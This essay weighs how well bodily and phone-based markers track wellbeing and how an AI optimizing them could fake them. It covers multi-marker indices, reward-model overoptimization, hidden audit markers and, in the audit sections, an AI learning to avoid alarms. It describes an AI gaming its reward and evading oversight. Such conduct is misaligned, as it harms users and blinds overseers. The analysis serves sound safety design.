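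Drugs can increase movement while making people feel terrible. Some medicines, especially antipsychotics, can cause akathisia, an unbearable inner restlessness that may make people pace, rock or shift from foot to foot for hours. The distress can be severe enough to contribute to suicidal thoughts. A phone would count the pacing as steps, and an AI that rewarded activity would treat the side effect as a benefit. If a doctor then lowered the dose and the patient could sit still, the system would record a decline.

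The effects of stimulants are less predictable. Amphetamine can make people more active and keep them awake, but stimulant medication often reduces restless movement in people with ADHD. The same class of drug might therefore raise one user's activity score and lower another's, whether or not it was helping either of them. Recordings of akathisia and stimulant effects come mainly from sensors worn on the wrist, waist or ankle rather than from phones. A phone lying on a table misses most fidgeting.

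Illness can have a similar effect. In one study in the 2026 review, people with worsening depression moved around less, but people who visited more places tended to have more symptoms of mania. Mania can feel wonderful for a while, but it can also bring irritability, reckless spending and a crash afterwards. A system that maximized the number of places people visited might count the start of a manic episode as a success.

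### When changing the behavior helps

Walking differs from the motorized cradle because a walk can affect mood directly.

```
cradle shakes phone  --->  step count

person goes for walk --->  step count
                     --->  mood
```

A smile or a hormone reading mainly results from how someone feels and has at most a modest effect on it. Going out, seeing friends and putting the phone away can be causes of mood as well as results of it. *Longitudinal Relationships Between Depressive Symptom Severity and Phone-Measured Mobility* (2022) cites surveys in which people who became less mobile had worse depression later, and vice versa. Surveys can't prove causation, since an injury could lead to both, but researchers can test for it by changing the behavior in an experiment and measuring mood.

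Behavioral activation, an established treatment for depression, is built on this idea. Patients record what they do and how they feel, then plan enjoyable or important activities that they have been avoiding. They carry out the plan without waiting for their mood to lift. COBRA, a large trial in England, compared behavioral activation with cognitive behavioral therapy, which works more directly on patients' thoughts. Junior mental health workers delivered the behavioral activation, while more highly trained therapists delivered the cognitive behavioral therapy. Both groups received therapy, so the trial couldn't measure how much patients would have improved without it.

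The treatment would probably increase many patients' location entropy, but that isn't its goal. The therapist asks what each activity was like, and if a weekly visit to a critical relative makes the patient feel worse, they can drop it from the plan. An app that copied the outings without asking about mood would leave out the step that shows which activities help.

Using the phone less can also improve mood. In an experiment published in 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and people felt better without it. Participants in this kind of research often fail to stay off the site, and the payment made that less likely. However, the experiment covered only one social network, and people who left it could still spend the time on their phones in other ways.

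In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) blocked all internet access on participants' phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group started the block immediately. The other served as a comparison group for the first two weeks, carrying on as usual, and then started its own block.

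In the first group, average screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. Wellbeing, which combined life satisfaction with positive and negative feelings, improved by 0.46 standard deviations, using the standard deviation of the change across people. The comparison group hardly changed until its own block began, then improved too. Across both groups, wellbeing improved by 0.45 standard deviations and mental health, which included symptoms of depression and anxiety, by 0.56.

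The researchers also used experience sampling, texting people four times a week to ask how they felt at that moment, from 1 to 10. During the first two weeks, people with the block averaged 6.62 and the comparison group 6.02, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The gap grew as the weeks went on. This is good evidence that experienced wellbeing improved, and that people were not just pleased at the end for having kept to the plan.

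Castelo and colleagues found that people without mobile internet spent more time socializing in person, exercising and being in nature, and that these changes partly explained the benefit. The participants also reported watching and reading less media on any device, so they hadn't simply moved their scrolling to a laptop. An AI that measured only phone screen time couldn't have ruled out that switch.

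Other results from the trial are less striking than they may seem. The researchers report that 91% of participants improved in at least one of wellbeing, mental health and attention, but 87.5% would be expected to do so if each had been equally likely to rise or fall by chance, independently of the others. They also note that the effect on depression was larger than the average effect of antidepressants, while warning that the people and treatments were very different. Estimates for antidepressants usually subtract the improvement patients get from a placebo, which was not possible here because there is no placebo for blocking the internet. Participants knew they were in the group with the block, and many probably expected to feel better.

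Most people also found the block hard to keep to. Of the 467 who agreed to take part, 266 set up the blocking app and only 119 kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. The main results are more trustworthy because they include people who didn't comply, but all the participants had volunteered, and about a third dropped out before the end. Adrian Ward, one of the researchers, advises employers to let staff choose whether to take part, according to Texas McCombs' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. If an AI imposed a block on people who depend on their phones for work or directions, their screen time might fall by the same amount, but they might react very differently.

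*Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone* (2023) found that using the phone for an hour less each day over two weeks improved mental health more than 30 extra minutes of physical activity did. A system rewarded for increasing people's step counts would have chosen the exercise, even though it helped less.

A system rewarded for low screen time could reduce phone use too much. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* (2024) describes a German experiment in which people spent a week without their smartphones, using them an hour less each day, or using them as usual. Giving up and cutting down both raised life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety. Four months later, the people who had only cut down were doing better than those who had given up their phones.

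## Whether several markers together are harder to mislead

Each of the six markers can go wrong without affecting the others. Parkinson's disease flattens a person's voice but doesn't make their text messages gloomier. Slow breathing raises heart-rate variability without making anyone smile, and a motorized cradle adds steps to a phone without changing its owner's cortisol. A designer could therefore combine all six into one index. Errors that affect only one marker would partly cancel out, so the index should track wellbeing better than the individual markers do.

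The index might also be harder to fake. An AI could raise one marker with a drug or a trick, but it would need other tricks for the rest. With enough markers, the easiest way to improve all of them at once might be to make people happier.

### How far feeling, face and body move together

Psychologists call how closely feelings, expressions and bodily responses change together "coherence". If coherence were high, a few markers would be enough to tell how someone felt. In *The tie that binds*, Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005) tested coherence within individuals by showing them a film chosen to both amuse and sadden them. People's facial expressions followed their feelings closely, but their bodily responses were only modestly related to either. Expressions and bodily responses were more closely related when people were more amused, but not when they were sadder.

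Adding more bodily measures doesn't necessarily show whether a feeling is pleasant. In *Coherence Between Subjective Experience and Physiology in Emotion* (2020), 63 people watched emotional films while continuously rating their feelings with a dial. The researchers combined heartbeat, sweating, blood pressure and several measures of the pulse into one score and compared it with the intensity of each feeling, counting very negative and very positive feelings as equally intense. An AI rewarded for raising a score like this could do so as easily with a horror film as with a comedy.

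Bodily signs matched feelings most closely during the most intense film. They also matched more closely in people with higher wellbeing and in those who said they rarely hid their emotions. An index of bodily signs would therefore probably be least accurate for unhappy people who hide their feelings, the people a happiness optimizer would most need to identify.

Coherence also appears outside the laboratory. *Capturing emotion coherence in daily life* followed people for four weeks with portable sensors and repeated questions about their feelings. On average, body and feeling moved together, but much more in some people than in others. *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* suggests that the link should be only modest because people interpret bodily signals in light of their situation and goals. For example, a pounding heart can feel like dread before an exam and excitement before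 a concert.

A 2018 meta-analysis of about 200 experiments, led by Erika Siegel, found no bodily pattern that clearly distinguished one emotion from another. Responses varied a lot even within a single emotion, such as fear. An AI therefore can't assume that a combination of heart rate, sweating and breathing means the same thing in everyone.

Some markers respond more to a person's surroundings than to their feelings. In *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, people's pupils widened when pictures excited them, but how pleasant the pictures were had no reliable overall effect. The brightness of the pictures affected pupil size more than two and a half times as much as excitement did and was unrelated to how people felt, so an AI rewarded for wide pupils could widen them by dimming the screen.

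### An index of six markers

Suppose six markers each have a correlation of 0.2 with wellbeing, and their errors are independent of each other. All are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and higher scores are better, so low cortisol counts as a high score.

```
each marker = 0.2 × wellbeing + error      (variance of error: 0.96)

variance of the average of six:   0.04 + 0.96 / 6 = 0.20
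its correlation with wellbeing:   0.2 / √0.20     = 0.45
```

This is a large improvement for a system that only chooses among existing options. In the earlier example of 100 evenings, the index would let the AI pick an evening about 1.1 standard deviations better than average, compared with 0.5 for a single marker.

The real markers differ more in strength. The studies in earlier sections suggest correlations with wellbeing of about 0.02 at best for cortisol, 0.06 for heart-rate variability, 0.30 for facial expression, 0.15 for tone of voice, 0.15 for words on social media and 0.12 for location. If their errors were independent, a plain average of these markers would have a correlation of 0.31, hardly better than facial expression alone. Giving the stronger markers more weight would raise it to about 0.37. These figures are rough because the studies measured different feelings in different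 groups, and the location figure is for depression.

The errors are probably not independent either, since flu, for example, keeps people at home, makes them hoarse and lowers their heart-rate variability. If the errors of any two markers in the first example had a correlation of 0.3, the index's correlation with wellbeing would fall from 0.45 to 0.30. Adding more markers of the same kind could never raise it above 0.35.

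The problem is greater when the AI can change the markers. Suppose a drug shifts one marker by 3 standard deviations in the favorable direction without affecting wellbeing. The average of the six rises by 0.5. If wellbeing causes the correlation of 0.2, then raising wellbeing by one standard deviation raises the average by only 0.2. To match the drug, the AI would have to improve a person's wellbeing by 2.5 standard deviations.

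Few real interventions come close to that. Blocking mobile internet improved mood by about a third of a standard deviation, which would raise the index by about 0.07, roughly a seventh of the drug's effect. So faking a marker may still be easier than making people happier, even when the index includes many other markers.

Adding markers would reduce the drug's effect on the average. With 24 markers instead of six, the drug would raise the average as much as a 0.6 standard deviation gain in wellbeing would, rather than a gain of 2.5. But an AI that found an equally strong trick for every marker would raise the average by 3 standard deviations, however many markers there were.

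### Scoring people by their lowest marker

The designer could instead use the lowest marker as the index, so that one very good reading couldn't make up for five poor ones. The median, the midpoint between the third-highest and fourth-highest of the six readings, is a compromise. The last two columns of the table show how many standard deviations wellbeing would have to improve to raise each index as much as a shift of 3 in one marker would.

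| Index | Correlation with wellbeing | Drug always shifts the same marker | AI shifts whichever marker is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 0.20 | 15 | 15 |
| Average of six | 0.45 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Median of six | 0.40 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Lowest of six | 0.30 | 0.5 | 3.1 |

The lowest-marker rule works well against a drug that always acts on the same marker, because that marker usually isn't the lowest and raising it often makes no difference. But an AI that can see the readings could raise whichever marker is lowest, then move on to the next, and it would gain more under this rule than under the average.

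The rule also makes the index noisier, because a single reading that is low by chance can determine the result. With a correlation of 0.30, the lowest of six markers is only about as accurate as the average of two or three.

Raising only the lowest of the six markers would also treat some people badly. For someone with Parkinson's disease, the lowest marker might always be their voice, so the AI would ignore the other five. Comparing people only with their own usual readings would help with this, but not with activities that improve wellbeing while worsening one marker, as hard exercise does when it raises cortisol.

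### Suppressing two stress responses at once

Researchers have used drugs to shift two sets of stress markers in the same people: cortisol, from the HPA axis, and markers of sympathetic nervous system activity, including heart rate and alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva that rises with stress. Andrews and colleagues had already suppressed cortisol alone with dexamethasone, without reducing the stress people felt.

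Andrews and Pruessner (2013), in *The Combined Propranolol/TSST Paradigm*, gave 15 healthy young men 80 mg of propranolol, a beta-blocker, and 15 others a placebo. An hour later, all 30 went through the Trier test. Propranolol lowered the men's heart rate and amylase throughout the session, but their cortisol rose higher after the test than the placebo group's.

Andrews and Pruessner had expected the drug to make the test feel less stressful. Felt stress rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The experiment had 15 men in each group, though, so it would usually have missed any benefit smaller than about one standard deviation.

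The rise in cortisol supports using a multi-marker index, because one marker worsened when the drug improved another. A larger project tested whether two drugs together could improve both markers. Ali, Cooperman and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of suppressing the biological stress systems on social threat-assessment*, randomly assigned 161 men and women to dexamethasone, propranolol, both drugs or neither before the Trier test. The first two columns of figures below show how much each group's cortisol and amylase rose, on a standardized scale where lower means a smaller stress response. The last two columns combine those group averages in the two ways already described, treating the higher marker as the worse one.

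| Group | Cortisol | Amylase | Average of the two | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Propranolol | 0.66 | −0.49 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Dexamethasone | −0.49 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Both drugs | −0.39 | −0.44 | −0.42 | −0.39 |

An AI that used the average would have rated either drug as calming and the two together as much more so. An AI that used the worse marker would not have been misled by either drug alone, since both groups would have scored worse than placebo, but it would have rated the combination as a great success.

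Ali and colleagues (2017) compared 22 people who took both drugs with 24 who took two placebos. Neither system responded to the test in the people on the drugs, yet they felt as stressed as the placebo group, and their mood and self-esteem fell by a similar amount. A study this size would usually miss a benefit smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, so it can't rule out a moderate one.

The 2017 participants were an early part of the 161-person project, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The later paper confirms in a larger group that the drugs suppressed both markers, but it doesn't compare felt stress across the four groups. It does report how threatening people found photographs of faces, on a scale from 1 to 10. After the stress test, ratings of angry faces rose by 0.09 in people given both drugs and fell by 0.21 in those given placebo. The difference is small, and it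 does not suggest that suppressing both systems made people feel safer.

The effects of each drug alone differed between men and women. In a paper on sex differences from the same project, Ali and colleagues found that when one stress system was suppressed in men, the other compensated by responding more strongly, and their mood did not worsen significantly. In women, the other system was more active before the test but responded less to it. Propranolol, like dexamethasone, worsened women's mood in response to the test even though it improved a marker of stress.

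### A trial in which propranolol helped

The best evidence that propranolol can reduce felt stress comes from *β-Adrenergic Contributions to Emotion and Physiology During an Acute Psychosocial Stressor* (MacCormack, Armstrong-Carter and colleagues, 2021). In this preregistered, double-blind trial, ninety healthy young adults took either 40 mg of propranolol or a placebo before the Trier test and rated 40 emotions on a scale from 1 to 5.

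In people taking placebo, agitated negative feelings such as stress rose by 0.75 points from just before the test to just after it. The rise was 0.22 points, or about 30%, smaller in people taking propranolol (p = 0.026). The drug didn't affect feelings at rest, and it had no reliable effect on positive or low-energy emotions. Both groups rated the tasks as equally difficult and unpleasant.

MacCormack and colleagues give good reasons why earlier experiments might have missed this. Most had fewer than 20 people on propranolol, and many asked only one question about stress or anxiety. The 2013 study had both weaknesses, and the 2017 study was not much larger. But MacCormack's team tested a lower dose and only one drug, so their result can't show whether people on both drugs felt slightly better than those on placebo.

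The markers still overstated the benefit. The team measured the delay between the electrical signal that starts a heartbeat and the moment the heart begins to pump blood. Sympathetic activity shortens this delay. The Trier tasks shortened it by 10.7 milliseconds on placebo, and propranolol prevented 9.7 milliseconds of that change, or about 90%. An AI that judged stress by this measure would have credited the drug with roughly three times the relief that people felt.

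Propranolol may not have worked through its effect on the heart. It enters the brain, so it could have changed people's feelings directly. If it did, a device that had the same effect on the heart but did not enter the brain would improve the marker just as much without making the person feel better.

### Ensembles of reward models

Chatbot developers have a similar problem. They often train a reward model, software that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Optimizing answers for a smaller model's score kept raising that score, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

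One proposed remedy is an ensemble, meaning several reward models that score the same answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) found that the decline was much smaller when training used either the lowest score in the ensemble or an average that was lowered when the models disagreed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) also found that ensembles helped, but they didn't solve the problem because all the models sometimes made the same mistake and the chatbot learned to exploit it. Ensembles worked better when the models' training began to differ at an earlier stage.

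Two reward models trained on the same ratings are likely to share errors. Bodily markers are less prone to this because they can measure very different things, as a hormone test and a webcam do. But disagreement between markers is a useful warning only if it persists after the intervention. When people took both dexamethasone and propranolol, cortisol and amylase gave matching but incorrect indications of how people felt.

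Another remedy is to penalize a chatbot for moving too far from its original way of writing, as Jaques and colleagues did. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can fail if extreme errors in the reward are common enough. A chatbot could then get an arbitrarily high reward without becoming more useful than before training. The reward models Kwa and colleagues examined didn't seem to have such errors.

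A single extreme reading, such as the heart-rate variability of someone with atrial fibrillation, could dominate an average of six markers, and some markers may be more prone to this than others. Using the median instead, or capping each marker at the top of its healthy range, would limit the effect. Neither method would stop an AI from pushing several markers to the top of their healthy ranges.

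### Markers that the AI never sees

Designers could reward the AI for raising three of the six markers and hide the other three from it. They would then compare the hidden markers in people who use the system and people who don't. If a trick raised only the rewarded markers, the hidden ones would be no higher in users than in non-users.

A hidden cortisol test would have caught the effect of propranolol in the 2013 experiment if the AI had been rewarded for a slower heart. It would have failed when both drugs were given, because the second drug also suppressed cortisol. The test could also reject something that works. In the trial by MacCormack and colleagues, propranolol reduced negative feelings but didn't change the cortisol response, so it would have failed the test.

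Hiding markers makes the reward less accurate, since the average of three has a correlation of only 0.33 with wellbeing in the earlier example. The hidden markers are also too noisy to check any one person's wellbeing. Even if the AI improved wellbeing by a full standard deviation, designers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it in the hidden average. That would be easy for a company with a million users but impossible for a clinic with 50 patients.

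The hidden markers also become less useful each time designers act on them. If a company tries 100 versions of its system and releases the one with the best readings on those markers, it is selecting for those readings, even though the AI never saw them. This pressure is much weaker than direct reward, and designers can reduce it by saving at least one marker for a final check.

### Markers used only for audits

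Markers could also serve only as warnings. No one would reward the AI for improving them, but a person would investigate any unusual reading. This use suits cortisol, which is more useful for detecting disease than for comparing healthy people's happiness.

Auditors should investigate readings that look too good as well as those that look bad. In the six-marker example, wellbeing would have to rise by 15 standard deviations to raise one marker by 3, so a 3-standard-deviation jump in a marker almost certainly has another cause. Similarly, someone whose cortisol and amylase both stay flat during a frightening interview is more likely to have taken a drug than to be perfectly calm.

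An audit works less well if the AI can learn what triggers it. Suppose the designers shut down or retrain the system after every alarm, and versions that avoid alarms survive. Those versions might shift all six markers by 0.5 standard deviations rather than one marker by 3. The average would rise by the same 0.5, but no single reading would look strange. Random inspections would help, because inspectors might then ask even people with ordinary readings what the AI had told them to take.

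### Checking against what people report

Experience sampling is a better check than hidden markers. Designers could randomly assign some users to the AI's suggestions and others to a comparison group, then sample the moods of both. The answers would go to the designers, not the AI. If the index improved much more than the answers did, the designers would know that the AI had raised the markers without a matching improvement in people's moods.

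This requires fewer people than hidden markers do. Assuming a week of mood ratings has a correlation of 0.7 with experienced wellbeing, a little over 30 people in each group would be enough to detect an improvement of one standard deviation. More realistic improvements are smaller, and detecting one of a third of a standard deviation would take about nine times as many people. A large app could still manage that, and it could question a different few hundred users each month so that no one had to answer for long.

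Checking the index against people's reported moods has to continue after launch, because the AI could later learn to raise the index without making people happier. The check should also include people for whom bodily signs are least accurate, such as those who habitually hide their feelings, and follow up with those who stop answering. If the people who feel worst are the first to stop, the remaining answers will make the system look better than it is.

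Even if the timing of the questions is kept secret, an AI that talks to its users could still influence their answers, for example by telling them every day how well they are doing. Designers could question some users again several weeks after they stop using the system, when its encouragement should have worn off, and compare their answers with those of people who have never used it.
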